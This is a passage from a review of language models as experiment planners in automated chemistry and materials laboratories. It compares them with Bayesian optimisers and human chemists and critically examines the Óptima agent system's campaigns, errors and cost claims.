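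| What to do when something breaks | People fixed the stock solutions and the checking software | Agents corrected code and people maintained the machines | Agents repeated failed measurements |

Much of what the quantum agents did was translation, as was much of AutoDNA's data-storage run. The same may be true of an automated enzyme laboratory that Zhang and colleagues built. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes how the laboratory's language model turned plain instructions into protocols. After three rounds, the laboratory had found an enzyme with a sequencing error rate 37% lower than that of a commercial one. Zhang and colleagues mention active learning in the title of their own paper, so a narrow method probably helped to choose which enzymes to test.

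*Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review of catalyst research, similarly describes language models as best suited to providing a flexible interface for finding information, planning and using tools. Most of the studies it covers relied on constrained tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight.

Translation can require broad knowledge, but much of it can happen before a campaign begins. Once AutoDNA has a command for setting a temperature, a Bayesian optimiser could use the same command. Anthropic is developing a common interface of this kind, the Model Hardware Standard, which it previewed in August 2026. Zhu and Cai note that laboratories testing it still had failures that required an expert's physical insight. A restricted planner could therefore use an interface built by people or a general model, but might need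 their help again when the equipment changed.

The translation argument doesn't work for the Ginkgo study, because GPT-5 chose the recipes while Ginkgo's staff and software handled the translation. The study doesn't show whether a conventional optimiser could have found equally good recipes with the same number of tests, since Smith and colleagues didn't run one for comparison. Controlled comparisons elsewhere provide better evidence on whether language models learn from experimental results.

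The clearest signs of reasoning beyond optimisation were GPT-5's suggestions for new reagents and AutoDNA's addition of a surfactant and instruction to close the tubes. These choices draw on biochemistry or laboratory practice and require no understanding of people or institutions, so an AI restricted to laboratory science could in principle make them too. However, these models learned from very broad collections of text, so their successes don't show that a model trained only on scientific material would reason as well.

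Zhu and Cai describe a 2025 benchmark of language-model agents that operated an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a fine probe across it. Models that answered questions about the field well did not reliably run the instrument well. Some also departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking".

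## Language models compared with optimisers and chemists as planners

Several studies have compared language models directly with conventional optimisers, which the Ginkgo campaign did not do. Most used simulations or data from experiments that chemists had already done.

A language model can choose a good experiment by using chemistry it learned in training or found in a paper during the campaign, or by inferring something from the campaign's results. A basic Bayesian optimiser can only use the results. The difference matters for invention because a planner that relies mostly on existing knowledge should do well in widely studied chemistry and much less well where nobody has published anything useful.

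### Familiar reactions

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation. It used six sets of published data in which chemists had measured every combination of the listed ingredients and conditions, so a planner could choose an experiment and look up its result. Each planner ran 20 campaigns of 20 experiments on each set. The language models received the goal, the names of all the options and the results so far, and had to give a hypothesis and reasons with each choice.

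| Reaction | Possible experiments | How the planners compared |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, scored by conversion | 960 | Even random choice typically reached almost 100% |
| Suzuki coupling, scored by yield | 3,696 | Bayesian optimisation and the leading models both did well |
| Buchwald–Hartwig amination | 4,608 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly ahead |
| Reductive amination of staurosporine | 768 | Anthropic and OpenAI models clearly ahead |
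| Amide coupling | 648 | Models did well, and chemical descriptors helped the optimiser |
| Chan–Lam coupling | 1,920 | Bayesian optimisation ahead on the strictest scoring |

To measure the size of a lead, MacKnight and colleagues compared the best result of every model campaign with the best result of every optimiser campaign, using

δ = P(model's result is higher) − P(optimiser's result is higher).

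δ was above 0.5 for the two amination reactions. If there were no ties, a randomly chosen model campaign would beat a randomly chosen optimiser campaign more than 75% of the time.

The models may have seen some of these measurements in training, since the Buchwald–Hartwig data has been public since 2018. MacKnight and colleagues point to the amide data as evidence against memorisation, because it appeared so recently that the training text probably did not include it. This is a reasonable argument that the models had not memorised the specific yields, but amide coupling is very common in medicinal chemistry, so they could still have recalled which reagents usually work.

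The spread of the models' choices gives another clue. For a variable with n options, the team calculated

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ / log₂ n,

where pⱼ is the share of a campaign's experiments that used option j. If there are four solvents and a planner uses each of them five times, H is 1. If it uses the same solvent every time, H is 0. The models generally scored higher than Bayesian optimisation, so they didn't win just by repeating a remembered recipe with small changes. Their knowledge seems to have helped them sample widely among sensible options.

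Planners that began with some knowledge also had an advantage because the campaigns were short. These reactions have three to five variables, so 20 experiments amount to between four and seven per variable. An optimiser's lead over random choice tends to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, so a longer campaign might have narrowed the gap.

The advantage disappeared on the Chan–Lam data, which differs from the rest in several ways. Chemists have studied the reaction less. The planner has to raise the yield of one product while keeping the yield of another low, and each set of conditions has about three measurements that may disagree. The language models seemed to give too much weight to a single high measurement. Bayesian optimisation handles this better because it estimates uncertainty explicitly.

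Several models improved when the researchers gave them the paper that reported the Chan–Lam data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then did better than the optimiser. Because the paper is about finding the best conditions for this same reaction, the improvement shows that the models can use a relevant source they are given, but it is weak evidence that they had learned to deal with unfamiliar chemistry.

MacKnight and colleagues also recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous variables such as temperature, but none of their six datasets includes continuous variables, so this advice goes beyond what they tested. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) assesses reasoning models in both continuous and discrete settings and reaches a more favourable conclusion about them, as its title states.

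Some models also repeated experiments despite instructions not to. Those that did so frequently tended to settle early on mediocre conditions. Optimisation software avoids repeats by removing tested combinations from the list, and the same check would be easy to add to a language model.

### Replacing the results with wrong ones

Giving the planner false results is a more direct way to separate recall from learning. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, did this with BioDiscoveryAgent, a language-model agent that chooses which genes to switch off in human cells. It looks for genes that strongly affect a chosen measurement, such as the production of an immune signal. Each dataset covers more than 18,000 genes, of which between 654 and 943 count as hits. The agent picks 128 genes in each of five rounds and sees the results after every round.

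In the altered version, the software gave each gene another gene's result. The range of values stayed the same, but the results no longer contained information about which genes mattered. An agent that learned from these results would follow false leads and should find fewer hits.

The hits hardly changed. The table gives the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over five runs, with random choice for comparison.

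| Dataset | Real results | Shuffled results | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | 59.4 | 57.6 | 23.8 |
| IFNG | 78.8 | 79.4 | 26.0 |
| Carnevale | 43.8 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Sanchez | 31.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Sanchez Down | 51.8 | 57.6 | 34.6 |

Claude averaged 53 hits with real results and 54 with shuffled ones, against 30 for random choice. Its choices clearly reflected useful information about the genes, but it seems to have had that information before the first round. Two smaller models also did no better with real results. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 37 hits with real results and 39 with shuffled ones, and Qwen-2-7B averaged 28 and 30.

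The genes' results did contain a pattern that a planner could learn. Gupta and colleagues took Llama's internal numerical representations of the genes and fed them to a simple statistical method that fits a linear relationship and favours uncertain candidates. This method averaged 45 hits, compared with 37 when Llama chose the genes. But the team's claim that classical methods "consistently" win is too strong, because the linear method did worse than Llama on two of the five datasets, and a Gaussian process did extremely well on one and poorly on most of the others.

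The models' knowledge was most useful when they gave only part of the answer. In another method from the same team, the model names five promising genes and ordinary software fills the batch with similar, untested genes. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 91 hits this way, compared with 48 when the software picked the five starting genes at random. The model's knowledge therefore helped, even though the earlier test gave no sign that the agent was updating it.

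The result applies to three models that were already old by 2026, working without tools on lists of gene names. Gupta and colleagues also used Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini, but not in the shuffled test, so their study doesn't show whether those models would ignore wrong results too. A count of hits is also a coarse measure, because a model could revise its explanation after each round and still choose equally good genes.

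*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses another test of learning, which looks at how a model revises its predictions. A consistent planner should not expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction. Suppose it gives a recipe a 30% chance of working and would change this to 50% after a good preliminary result or 20% after a bad one. It must then think the good result has a one-in-three chance, because

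1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 20% = 30%.

A model that breaks this rule is not weighing new evidence properly, even if it scores well in the campaign. The study benchmarked the models on seven biochemical datasets. It dropped an eighth, on perovskites, from the main results because the models showed strong signs of having memorised it. It also notes that the models appeared to know the Suzuki reaction well, which is a reason for caution about two of the six datasets in MacKnight's comparison.

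### Combining a model with an optimiser

If language models are better at recall and optimisers at handling numbers, a combination should do better than either. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Liverpool in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* Their hybrid planner starts with experiments suggested by the language model. It then switches between Bayesian optimisation, new suggestions from the language model, and a mixed mode in which the language model picks from the optimiser's candidates. The planner relies more on the language model when progress stalls and the optimiser's surrogate model is highly uncertain.

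The main test simulated the photocatalyst search that the same group's mobile robot had carried out in 2020. The search had ten variables, including the light-absorbing catalyst, three dyes, two bases and two surfactants. Each planner ran 20 campaigns of 150 experiments. The highest possible rate of hydrogen production was 28.37 micromoles per hour.

| Planner | Average best after 25 experiments | Average best after 150 | Campaigns that found the optimum |
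|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation alone | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0 of 20 |
| With o4-mini | 7.5 | 20.2 | 1 of 20 |
| With Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.3 | 20.7 | 2 of 20 |
| With GPT-5 mini | 12.5 | 21.5 | 0 of 20 |
| With GPT-5 | 7.5 | 25.1 | 9 of 20 |
| With o3 | 10.5 | 25.3 | 4 of 20 |

The early lead came from chemical knowledge. An optimiser initially treats the three dyes as unrelated, so it has to learn separately that each one is harmful. Once one dye has failed, a language model can infer that the others will probably fail too. Cissé and colleagues point out that with 100 candidate dyes, their original algorithm would have considered each one individually.

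The lead might be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. The optimiser chose its first 50 experiments at random, which used a third of its budget and almost never found a mixture that worked. A version of Bayesian optimisation designed for many variables did better but still fell short of the hybrids. The language models could also search the web, and sometimes found the group's own paper on this chemistry. The paper doesn't directly give the best mixtures, but the models could extract rules from it, such as avoiding dyes and adding bases.

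This is why the team's second problem, a simulation of pétanque, is useful. In pétanque, players throw metal balls towards a target, and the simulation has seven variables to adjust. Papers on photocatalysis don't help with it, so a planner that succeeds must draw on general physics and the results of its simulated throws. The game doesn't completely remove prior knowledge, since any language model has been trained on text about how thrown objects move. A stricter control would give every variable a meaningless label, so the model would have no relevant prior knowledge to use.

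Cissé and colleagues found that the hybrids did better than Bayesian optimisation alone across the two problems. In some settings, a language model alone matched or beat the hybrids, and it did best when it chose one experiment at a time. This suggests some learning from results, because a model that relied only on recall would gain little from seeing each result before choosing the next experiment. In some cases, the models also recovered from deliberately misleading prompts.

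In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (2026), Caldas Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues use a language model as the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation. The model predicts the outcome of a new experiment, with an uncertainty, from earlier experiments given as examples, and the rest of the optimisation proceeds as usual.

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a language-model agent called Sara in charge of an optimiser. Sara can accept the optimiser's suggestion, adjust it or choose something else. It performed about as well as Ax, a standard package for Bayesian optimisation, when given no background information, and better than Ax when given relevant knowledge in ordinary language. It also outperformed LLAMBO, a method in which the language model proposes experiments without a separate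 statistical model.

These results, from synthetic and real-world benchmarks, separate the agent's contribution from the statistical model's fairly well. The agent added little when it had no relevant knowledge to recall, and the statistical model remained useful even when the agent had such knowledge.

### Chemists and a model in the same laboratory

The comparison most relevant to self-driving laboratories used real experiments and a human team. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, which the Liverpool group released in July 2026, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues again looked for mixtures that produce hydrogen under light. This time there were 25 ingredients to choose from, 13 liquids and 12 powders, including four kinds of nanoCOF (tiny light-absorbing organic particles), a platinum salt, ascorbic acid and the detergent SDS. A mixture could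 contain up to ten ingredients, which allows about seven million selections before applying the other rules or choosing amounts.

GPT-5.1 planned the first 23 batches, each with 16 mixtures. After the twentieth batch, people noticed that the strongest mixtures were overloading the hydrogen detector, so they cut the exposure to light from 60 minutes to 15. The model used the next three batches to remeasure its best mixtures under the new conditions.

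The campaign then split, and a team of chemists and the model each planned ten batches, or 160 experiments, starting from the same 368 results. The researchers ran the model's part twice with different instructions, shown in the table as run A and run B. At the end, the team made the best mixture from each campaign 15 more times.

| Planner | Different mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best mixture, in micromoles per hour (average ± standard deviation) |
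|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 ± 8 |
| GPT-5.1, run A | 75 | 117 ± 17 |
| GPT-5.1, run B | 64 | 103 ± 15 |

The best mixture from the model's first 20 batches gave 93 ± 3 in a separate test. All three campaigns improved on this starting point, and the chemists improved on it most.

The chemists' lead over run A is less certain than the averages suggest. The difference is 9, and with 15 repeats of each mixture its standard error is

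√(8²/15 + 17²/15) ≈ 4.9.

A gap of less than two standard errors could be partly measurement noise. The lead over run B is 23, more than five standard errors, so run B's mixture was almost certainly worse. The chemists' mixture also varied less between repeats.

*La Agente Óptima* compares the 34.7 person-hours of human reasoning in this campaign with about one hour by an agent. The team's time log shows that the chemists spent about 18 of those hours reviewing the model's data, discussing hypotheses and designing their first experiments, before they had seen any results of their own. They planned the first six batches together and the last four one at a time. More of the human effort therefore went into deciding what was worth testing than into choosing the next experiment after each result.

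### What the chemists tried that the model did not

In the model's data, SDS had greatly improved mixtures containing one of the particles, nanoCOF2. The chemists first hypothesised that SDS might do the same for the other three, so they tested each with it. They also tried every pair of particles, and later added much more platinum. Their best mixture contained nanoCOF4, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS.

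To check whether the model had overlooked this option by chance, Yeow and colleagues restarted it 20 times from the end of batch 23 and collected 16 proposals each time. Of the 320 proposals, 194 combined nanoCOF2 with ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS, and only two used nanoCOF4 in place of nanoCOF2 in that combination. The instructions had asked for substantial improvements and warned against searching too narrowly around the current best. In run A, the model did eventually find a good mixture of nanoCOF2 and nanoCOF4.

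The model's narrowness came partly from the researchers' instructions to repeat experiments to allow for noisy measurements, which left fewer experiments for new mixtures. The chemists also repeated experiments, but still tried a wider range of mixtures. They tested most of their early mixtures three times and used their whole last batch to remake their three best candidates.

Because they searched more broadly, the chemists used 48 of the 96 experiments in their first six batches to test mixtures with inorganic powders, several of which the model had never combined with the nanoCOFs. None of these powders ended up in the best mixture. If only the final result mattered, skipping them would have been better, although nobody could have known this beforehand.

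The chemists' successful ideas relied on chemical knowledge and on treating related ingredients as a group, so an AI restricted to chemistry might have come up with them too. A basic Bayesian optimiser would have had to learn about each nanoCOF separately, as it did with the dyes.

### Evidence that the model learned from results

The restarts also bear on the question the shuffled test raised. Yeow and colleagues restarted the model 20 times from the beginning, with the same task description and the same ten background files. Only two of its 320 first proposals combined nanoCOF2, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS. After 23 batches, the number was 194.

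The researchers kept the model and the background files the same, so the change must have come from the campaign's history and the updated instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that GPT-5.1 ignores experimental results, as the older models seemed to. However, this differs from the shuffled test because the history also contained the model's earlier hypotheses, so the model may have been following its own notes as well as the measurements. Restarting it with the same notes but shuffled hydrogen readings would help to separate the two.

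The model's recall was patchy by comparison. When the researchers removed the background files, it found the most relevant paper on nanoCOFs in only a quarter of its starts. In half of them, it found a paper reporting that SDS was harmful in a similar catalyst. It proposed any mixture with SDS in only four of the 20 starts without the files, compared with 14 of the 20 with them. The literature could therefore lead the model away from SDS, which experiments showed to be very useful.

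### Errors that nothing flagged

The model also made mistakes that produced valid recipes, so the robot carried them out without any warning. In the most lasting one, the model calculated how much platinum to use as if the platinum salt were pure platinum, when only about 40% of its weight is platinum. A mixture designed to contain 15% platinum by weight would have contained about 6%. The same mistake appeared in most of the restarts that attempted the calculation. It may have held the search back, since adding more platinum later improved the mixtures.

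Other errors were failures to keep track of the data:

- Batch 13 was identical to batch 12.
- After batch 15, the model reported that small changes in SDS made little difference, although halving the dose had reduced hydrogen production by almost half. It took until batch 19 to correct this.
- After batch 29 in run A, it went back to the best recipe from the 60-minute experiments, which used 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, although 1.25 millilitres had worked better at 15 minutes.

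The last error affected all the remaining batches. The researchers returned to batch 30 and reran the final four batches with a new prompt, but the model made the same mistake twice more. In run B, people watched the campaign and restarted the model when its analysis failed, which happened in four of the ten batches. The researchers attribute most of these problems to the limited amount of text the model can process at once and to failures of the tool it used to run code.

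Preventing most of these errors would not have required better chemical insight. A short program could have stored the best recipe for each exposure time, rejected an accidental copy of a whole batch and calculated the platinum content from the formula. This supports the hybrid designs, in which a language model suggests ideas and ordinary software handles the numbers. The experiment may also understate what the same model could do with better supporting software.

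### How far the result generalises

The 15 repeats of each best mixture reduce the uncertainty about that mixture, but not about the planner that found it. The chemists ran one campaign, and another team, or the same team starting again, might have done better or worse. The model's two runs ended 14 micromoles per hour apart, a larger gap than between run A and the chemists. Cissé and colleagues could run 20 campaigns for each planner only because they ran them on a computer.

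The chemists were not typical either. They were members of the team that designed the comparison, their group had worked on this type of catalyst for years, and they began with 368 results from experiments that the model had planned. GPT-5.1 was the only language model tested. A more recent one might avoid the memory lapses, and a chemistry with fewer closely related examples in the literature might be harder for both the model and the chemists. None of the 912 experiments belonged to a campaign planned by a Bayesian optimiser, so the study can't show whether a narrow planner would have outperformed the model, the chemists or both.

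## Setting up and revising an experimental campaign

GPT-5.1 and the Liverpool chemists started from the same 25 ingredients, limits and objective in their separate searches for a better photocatalyst. Somebody has to choose these before an optimiser can start, and may have to change them as results arrive. *La Agente Óptima*, released in September 2026 by a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, describes a system in which a general-purpose language model does much of this work. A Bayesian optimiser still chooses most of the experiments.

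The system, Óptima, works as follows:

1. A person describes the aim in ordinary language, and a coordinating agent turns it into a plan.
2. A specialist agent writes a program that sets out the variables, ranges and objective and connects the optimiser to the equipment.
3. The program runs the closed loop between the optimiser and the robot, without calling the language model for each experiment.
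4. Monitoring software alerts the coordinating agent when something needs attention. The agent can then explain the problem, have the program rewritten or propose an experiment itself.

The optimiser runs as a separate service that keeps all the results, so a revised campaign can start from the old data. The team tried Óptima on five computational searches and two robotic laboratories.

### Matching a contact angle

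In one of the laboratory campaigns, the operator asked Óptima for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. The contact angle is the angle at which a drop's edge meets the surface below. It is large when water beads up on a waxy surface, and adding detergent reduces it by making the drop spread. A robot mixed the liquids, photographed the drops and calculated each angle from the drop's outline.

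The operator chose the ingredients and the initial ranges, 0–60% ethanol and 0–1% SDS. The coordinating agent searched the literature and picked two starting mixtures, the better of which gave an angle of 71.4°. The specialist agent wrote the program, which recorded 180°, the largest angle possible, whenever an experiment failed to return an angle. This choice caused trouble later.

| Stage | What changed | New experiments | Best angle so far |
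|---|---|---|---|
| First campaign | | 14, one recorded as 180° | 70.3° |
| Second campaign | A lower limit on ethanol, without the false result | 7, two recorded as 180° | 68.6° |
| Third campaign | Failed measurements left out | 5, with no failures | 68.1° |
| Last experiment | The agent chose the mixture itself | 1 | 67.8° |

The first false result came from a suggestion to use 60% ethanol, which the robot couldn't make from its stock solutions. After the program recorded 180° for it, the next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol. The operator then explained that the robot could only reach 50%. The specialist lowered the ethanol limit and restarted the campaign with the 13 genuine measurements, and the optimiser soon reached 68.6° with a mixture containing 32% ethanol. The genuine data had not changed, so the false result had probably kept the optimiser from suggesting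 such mixtures earlier.

The other two failures were mixtures with 30–36% ethanol, which the robot could make. The experimentalist found that the backlight had shifted slightly relative to the drop, so the image software could no longer trace the drop's outline properly. Nobody told the agent this, and the program recorded 180° for both mixtures, although they were close to the best ones found so far.

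A simplified calculation shows why this matters. The optimiser was trying to minimise the distance from 65°, so it treated 180° as a miss of 115°. Suppose the surrogate model expected a miss of 5° everywhere. If another mixture's outcome had a correlation of 0.8 with the failed one, its predicted miss would become

5 + 0.8 × (115 − 5) = 93°.

Even with a correlation of 0.1, the predicted miss would rise to 16°. Real software rescales the data and combines many results, so its numbers would differ. But the best genuine results were only a few degrees apart, and one false result could easily outweigh them.

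When the agent reviewed the data, it recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing, not as a bad mixture. It proposed a third campaign that kept the 18 genuine results. The new program would retry a failed measurement up to twice and leave it out if it still failed. The operator approved the change.

### What the agent corrected

According to the body of the paper, the experimentalist found the physical fault, and Óptima found a mistake in the program that its own specialist had written. The abstract makes the stronger claim that Óptima "identified and corrected a mid-run measurement failure", which brought the angle from 71.4° to 67.8°.

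Most of the improvement also came before the agent's correction. The best angle fell by 3.6° in total, and 2.8° of that came by the end of the second campaign, which depended on the operator's information about ethanol. The third campaign lowered the angle by another 0.5°, and the last experiment by 0.4°.

These later gains are too small to separate from measurement noise. The robot measured the first starting mixture three times and got 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°, a spread of 2.2°. The correction made the data more accurate, but it is unclear whether it led to a better mixture.

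The abstract also says that the agent "correctly inferred" that these ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°. This inference rests mainly on one unrepeated measurement at the 50% ethanol limit. The agent was more cautious than the abstract implies. It recommended repeating the best mixture before drawing a chemical conclusion, and suggested a different detergent or a third ingredient if the result held.

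### Rebuilding a search space

One of the computational searches shows how the choice of variables can waste experiments. The task was to design a metal–organic framework that could separate xenon from krypton. These frameworks are porous crystals made of metal-containing nodes joined by organic links. Software assembled each design and calculated its pore size and volume in a few seconds.

The operator's instructions described a design as a network, a node and a link, so the specialist made each an independent variable. Seven networks, 40 nodes and ten links gave 2,800 combinations, but only 420 were possible, because a node fits a network only if it has the right number of connections. Of the first 30 trials, 15 were impossible designs, which the program scored as zero.

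The operator asked whether it made sense to continue. The agent recommended replacing the three variables with a single list of designs whose parts fit together. A new campaign used the 15 earlier successes as its starting data, and all 50 of its trials produced valid designs. The best overall score rose only slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502.

This was a sensible repair, but the program could have avoided the mistake by listing the valid designs before the first trial. It had already selected six compatible nodes for each of the seven networks, and combining these with ten links gives exactly 420 designs.

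The new list also contained only one of the seven networks. All 15 successes had used this network, but this is weak evidence for it because the other 15 trials were all impossible combinations, so Óptima had not tested a valid design with any of the other six. Only one of the first nine trials had been possible, and the optimiser then mostly stayed with that design's network. The zeros from impossible combinations may have made the other networks look bad when the problem was the choice of node.

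### What a failed experiment should count as

Óptima's campaigns handled failures in different ways.

| Campaign | What failed | What the optimiser received |
|---|---|---|
| Contact angle, first two versions | The robot couldn't make a mixture, or the software couldn't read the drop | 180° |
| Porous crystals, first version | The parts didn't fit together | Zero for both objectives |
| Cobalt catalysts | A calculation didn't finish properly | A heavy penalty on every objective |
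| Light-emitting molecules | A calculation crashed or ran out of time | Nothing |
| Flow chemistry | The measurement failed a quality check | Nothing |

A penalty makes some sense when the failure is permanent, as with parts that can never fit together. In the porous-crystal search, the optimiser learned to avoid impossible designs, and 14 of the 21 designs it chose were valid. Excluding impossible options from the start is better, because a penalty also lowers the predictions for similar options that might work.

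The cobalt campaign repeated the contact-angle mistake in another form. It searched 144 candidates for good catalysts by calculating their structures and electronic properties. Eight of the 14 calculations failed, seven because the atoms had not settled into a stable arrangement and one because it ran out of time. None of these failures showed that the candidate was a bad catalyst.

The agent identified this when it interpreted the campaign, and it recommended better starting structures instead of more optimisation. But the optimiser had already received the penalties, and eight of its ten suggestions came from one of the four chemical families. *La Agente Óptima* calls this the correct response to the data. It was a sensible response, but the penalties did not distinguish bad catalysts from ones that were hard to calculate.

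An objective can also yield valid data and still be the wrong measure. In the search for light-emitting molecules, Óptima looked for a rare energy ordering that gives a negative value. The operator had specified a type of calculation that can't reproduce this ordering properly, so the lowest value found was +0.22 electronvolts, although published values for the best molecules are about −0.34. The calculation ranked the molecules fairly well, so it could guide the search, but it could not have shown that the search had succeeded.

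### A flow-chemistry campaign

Óptima's longest campaign used a robotic flow reactor, in which the reaction mixture travelled through a narrow tube and passed under a lamp. A catalyst used the light to help attach a CF₃ group (one carbon and three fluorine atoms) to the starting molecule. A nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument then measured the yield from the product's fluorine signal.

The operator first uploaded five files that listed the available chemicals, the permitted amounts, the stock solutions and the measurement settings. From these files, the agent built a search space with seven variables: the catalyst, the activating reagent, the amounts of three chemicals, the light intensity and the time in the reactor. The operator had asked for any light intensity from 0 to 100%, but the agent read in the robot's technical description that the lamp had only five settings and restricted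 the search to those.

The operator wanted a high yield and "a green metric of your choice". The agent defined the score

G = 100 × [1 − (c + t + a + p)/4].

Here c, t and a are the amounts of catalyst, CF₃ source and activating reagent, each rescaled so that the lowest permitted amount is 0 and the highest is 1. The last term, p, is the light intensity multiplied by the rescaled time in the reactor. The optimiser then maximised approximately

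(yield/100)^0.8 × (G/100)^0.2,

which gives yield most of the weight.

After 20 experiments, the best yield was 48.5%, with a green score of 82.5. The operator then told the agent to maximise yield alone. The agent kept the earlier results, and the next experiment gave a yield of 58.8% with a green score of 74.4. The optimiser might have found these conditions without the change of objective, because they also score higher on the old formula (0.62 against 0.54).

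### What the operator had to catch

In the published conversation, the operator did more than approve plans. The first run failed because the NMR instrument rejected a measurement time of 1.64 seconds, and the specialist agent changed it to 1.6 seconds, which the instrument would accept. The operator noticed that the actual mistake was leaving the instrument on its default measurement instead of selecting the one for fluorine, for which 1.64 seconds was correct.

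The agent had warned that the default might be wrong, but only after the operator asked which measurement it would use. If the operator had accepted the new time, the instrument would probably have detected no product in any sample, however well the reaction had worked.

A stopping rule would eventually have limited the damage. The program was set to halt after five suspicious zero yields in a row, which might mean that the instrument had failed. *La Agente Óptima* says that telling such a fault from an unproductive part of the search space used to require human oversight and expertise, but in the conversation it was the operator who proposed the rule.

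A simple quality check prevented another error. One run gave an apparent yield of 25%, but the robot's software marked the measurement as failed, so the agent kept it out of the optimiser's data. The operator chose to repeat the experiment under the same conditions, and the yield was 48.5%.

The agent's general abilities were more useful after the first valid run gave a yield of exactly zero. At the operator's request, it downloaded the raw NMR data and confirmed that the instrument had used the fluorine measurement. It found a strong fluorine signal but no clear peak where the product should have appeared. This was good evidence that the instrument was working and the reaction had produced no detectable product.

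### Comparison with a human-directed campaign

The team compared this campaign with a human-directed one on the same reaction and equipment. Both used Bayesian optimisation, so the campaigns differed mainly in who set up and supervised the search.

| | Human-directed | Óptima |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Best yield after spending €98 on consumables | 63.9% | 58.8% |
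| Experiments with zero yield | 27 | 2 |
| Cost of consumables | €230 | €98 |
| Cost of the language models | None | €101 |
| Total, including electricity but not operators' time | €233 | €203 |

Óptima's total cost was 13% lower than the human-directed campaign's because its operators stopped it after fewer than half as many experiments. The human-directed campaign had reached a 63.9% yield by its tenth experiment, one of the starting conditions that people had arranged. After 23 experiments, it had a higher yield than Óptima and had used €116 of consumables, less than Óptima's total of €203. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Óptima was a cheaper way to reach a given yield.

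It also doesn't show how much labour Óptima saved, because the team didn't measure operators' time in either campaign. Óptima's operators sent 69 messages over about five days, and some of these messages involved careful checking.

Óptima had fewer zero yields partly because it explored less. Its six starting experiments were varied, but the other 17 all used the same catalyst and activating reagent. The best human-directed conditions used a closely related catalyst, full light and two minutes in the reactor. Óptima had tried that catalyst only once, for 20 minutes.

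The agent's best conditions used less reagent than the best human-directed conditions. Excluding solvent, the product weighed 19.6% as much as the chemicals that went into the reaction, compared with 15.3% for the human-directed conditions. But solvent makes up about 90% of the material, and when it is included, the human-directed conditions used less, at 49 grams of material per gram of product compared with 56 for the agent's. Because the two measures rank the conditions differently, somebody has to decide which one matters.

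The team acknowledges that this was not a controlled test. The campaigns had different search spaces and starting experiments, and the people directing the earlier one already knew the chemistry. Two campaigns can't show which approach is better in general.

### Prompting people to change course

In several of Óptima's campaigns, the agent reconsidered its approach only after an operator asked a question. By contrast, Argonne National Laboratory's AI advisor detects when a campaign may need to change, and people decide what to do.

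In *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (2025), Dai, Chan and colleagues used the advisor to improve films of a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The advisor tracks the trend in the results, compares statistical models and estimates which variables matter most. After 12 trials it indicated that progress had stalled, so the researchers switched to another model and refined the search space. The campaign ran for 64 trials in all.

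The advisor also identified the speed at which the robot deposited the film as an important variable. According to 01net.it's *Argonne-led AI “Adviser” Accelerates Robotic Design of Advanced Electronic Materials*, a reposted announcement, the researchers then investigated this speed more broadly and made further gains. A narrow statistical method can therefore help people revise a search space. But it can only rank variables that the laboratory already records, so someone else has to think of any that are missing.

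The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that the polymer's performance was 150% higher than with the previous leading technique. That increase measures the benefit of the whole laboratory, not the advisor's contribution. Jie Xu, who led the team, said in an Argonne National Laboratory announcement that the advisor had made a relatively static workflow highly adaptable. Her colleague Henry Chan told the University of Chicago that the interaction was still "mostly one-way", because the advisor doesn't learn from what people do with its advice.

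Equally simple statistics can help decide when to stop. In another of Óptima's computational searches, for phosphine ligands (molecules that bind to the metal in a catalyst), the agent detected that improvements were shrinking. It recommended ten more calculations and a rule for stopping when progress fell below about 1%. The operator asked for 20, which contributed only about 7% of the total progress by the campaign's overall measure. An ordinary program could apply the same rule, although someone would have to decide how much a small improvement was worth.

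### Which parts needed a language model

*La Agente Óptima* also uses two tests to compare ways of organising the language model's work. The first is a mathematical function with six variables, many misleading peaks and a best possible score of 1. The second uses 1,728 measured reactions whose yields were hidden from the agents. Each arrangement ran three times on each test, with 60 trials per run.

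| Arrangement | Average final score on the function | Runs that found a yield of at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist agent writes the program | 0.770 | 3 of 3 |
| The main agent writes the program | 0.557 | 3 of 3 |
| The main agent calls the optimiser at every step | 0.319 | 3 of 3 |
| The main agent writes its own optimiser | 0.411 | 1 of 3 |

The results support using an ordinary program and established optimisation software for the repeated loop. When the language model handled every step, it did much worse on the function and cost nearly as much as the full design. But every arrangement used GPT-5.4, so the test can't show whether a campaign needs a language model. Answering that would require a comparison with a standard optimiser that has a fixed, sensible setup and no language model.

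The team also tested eight models as the specialist, keeping the coordinating agent and optimisation service the same. Average final scores on the function ranged from 0.36 to 0.77, and average best yields from 73% to 100%. The specialist only set up the campaigns, so these gaps suggest setup can greatly affect results, although each average covers at most three runs.

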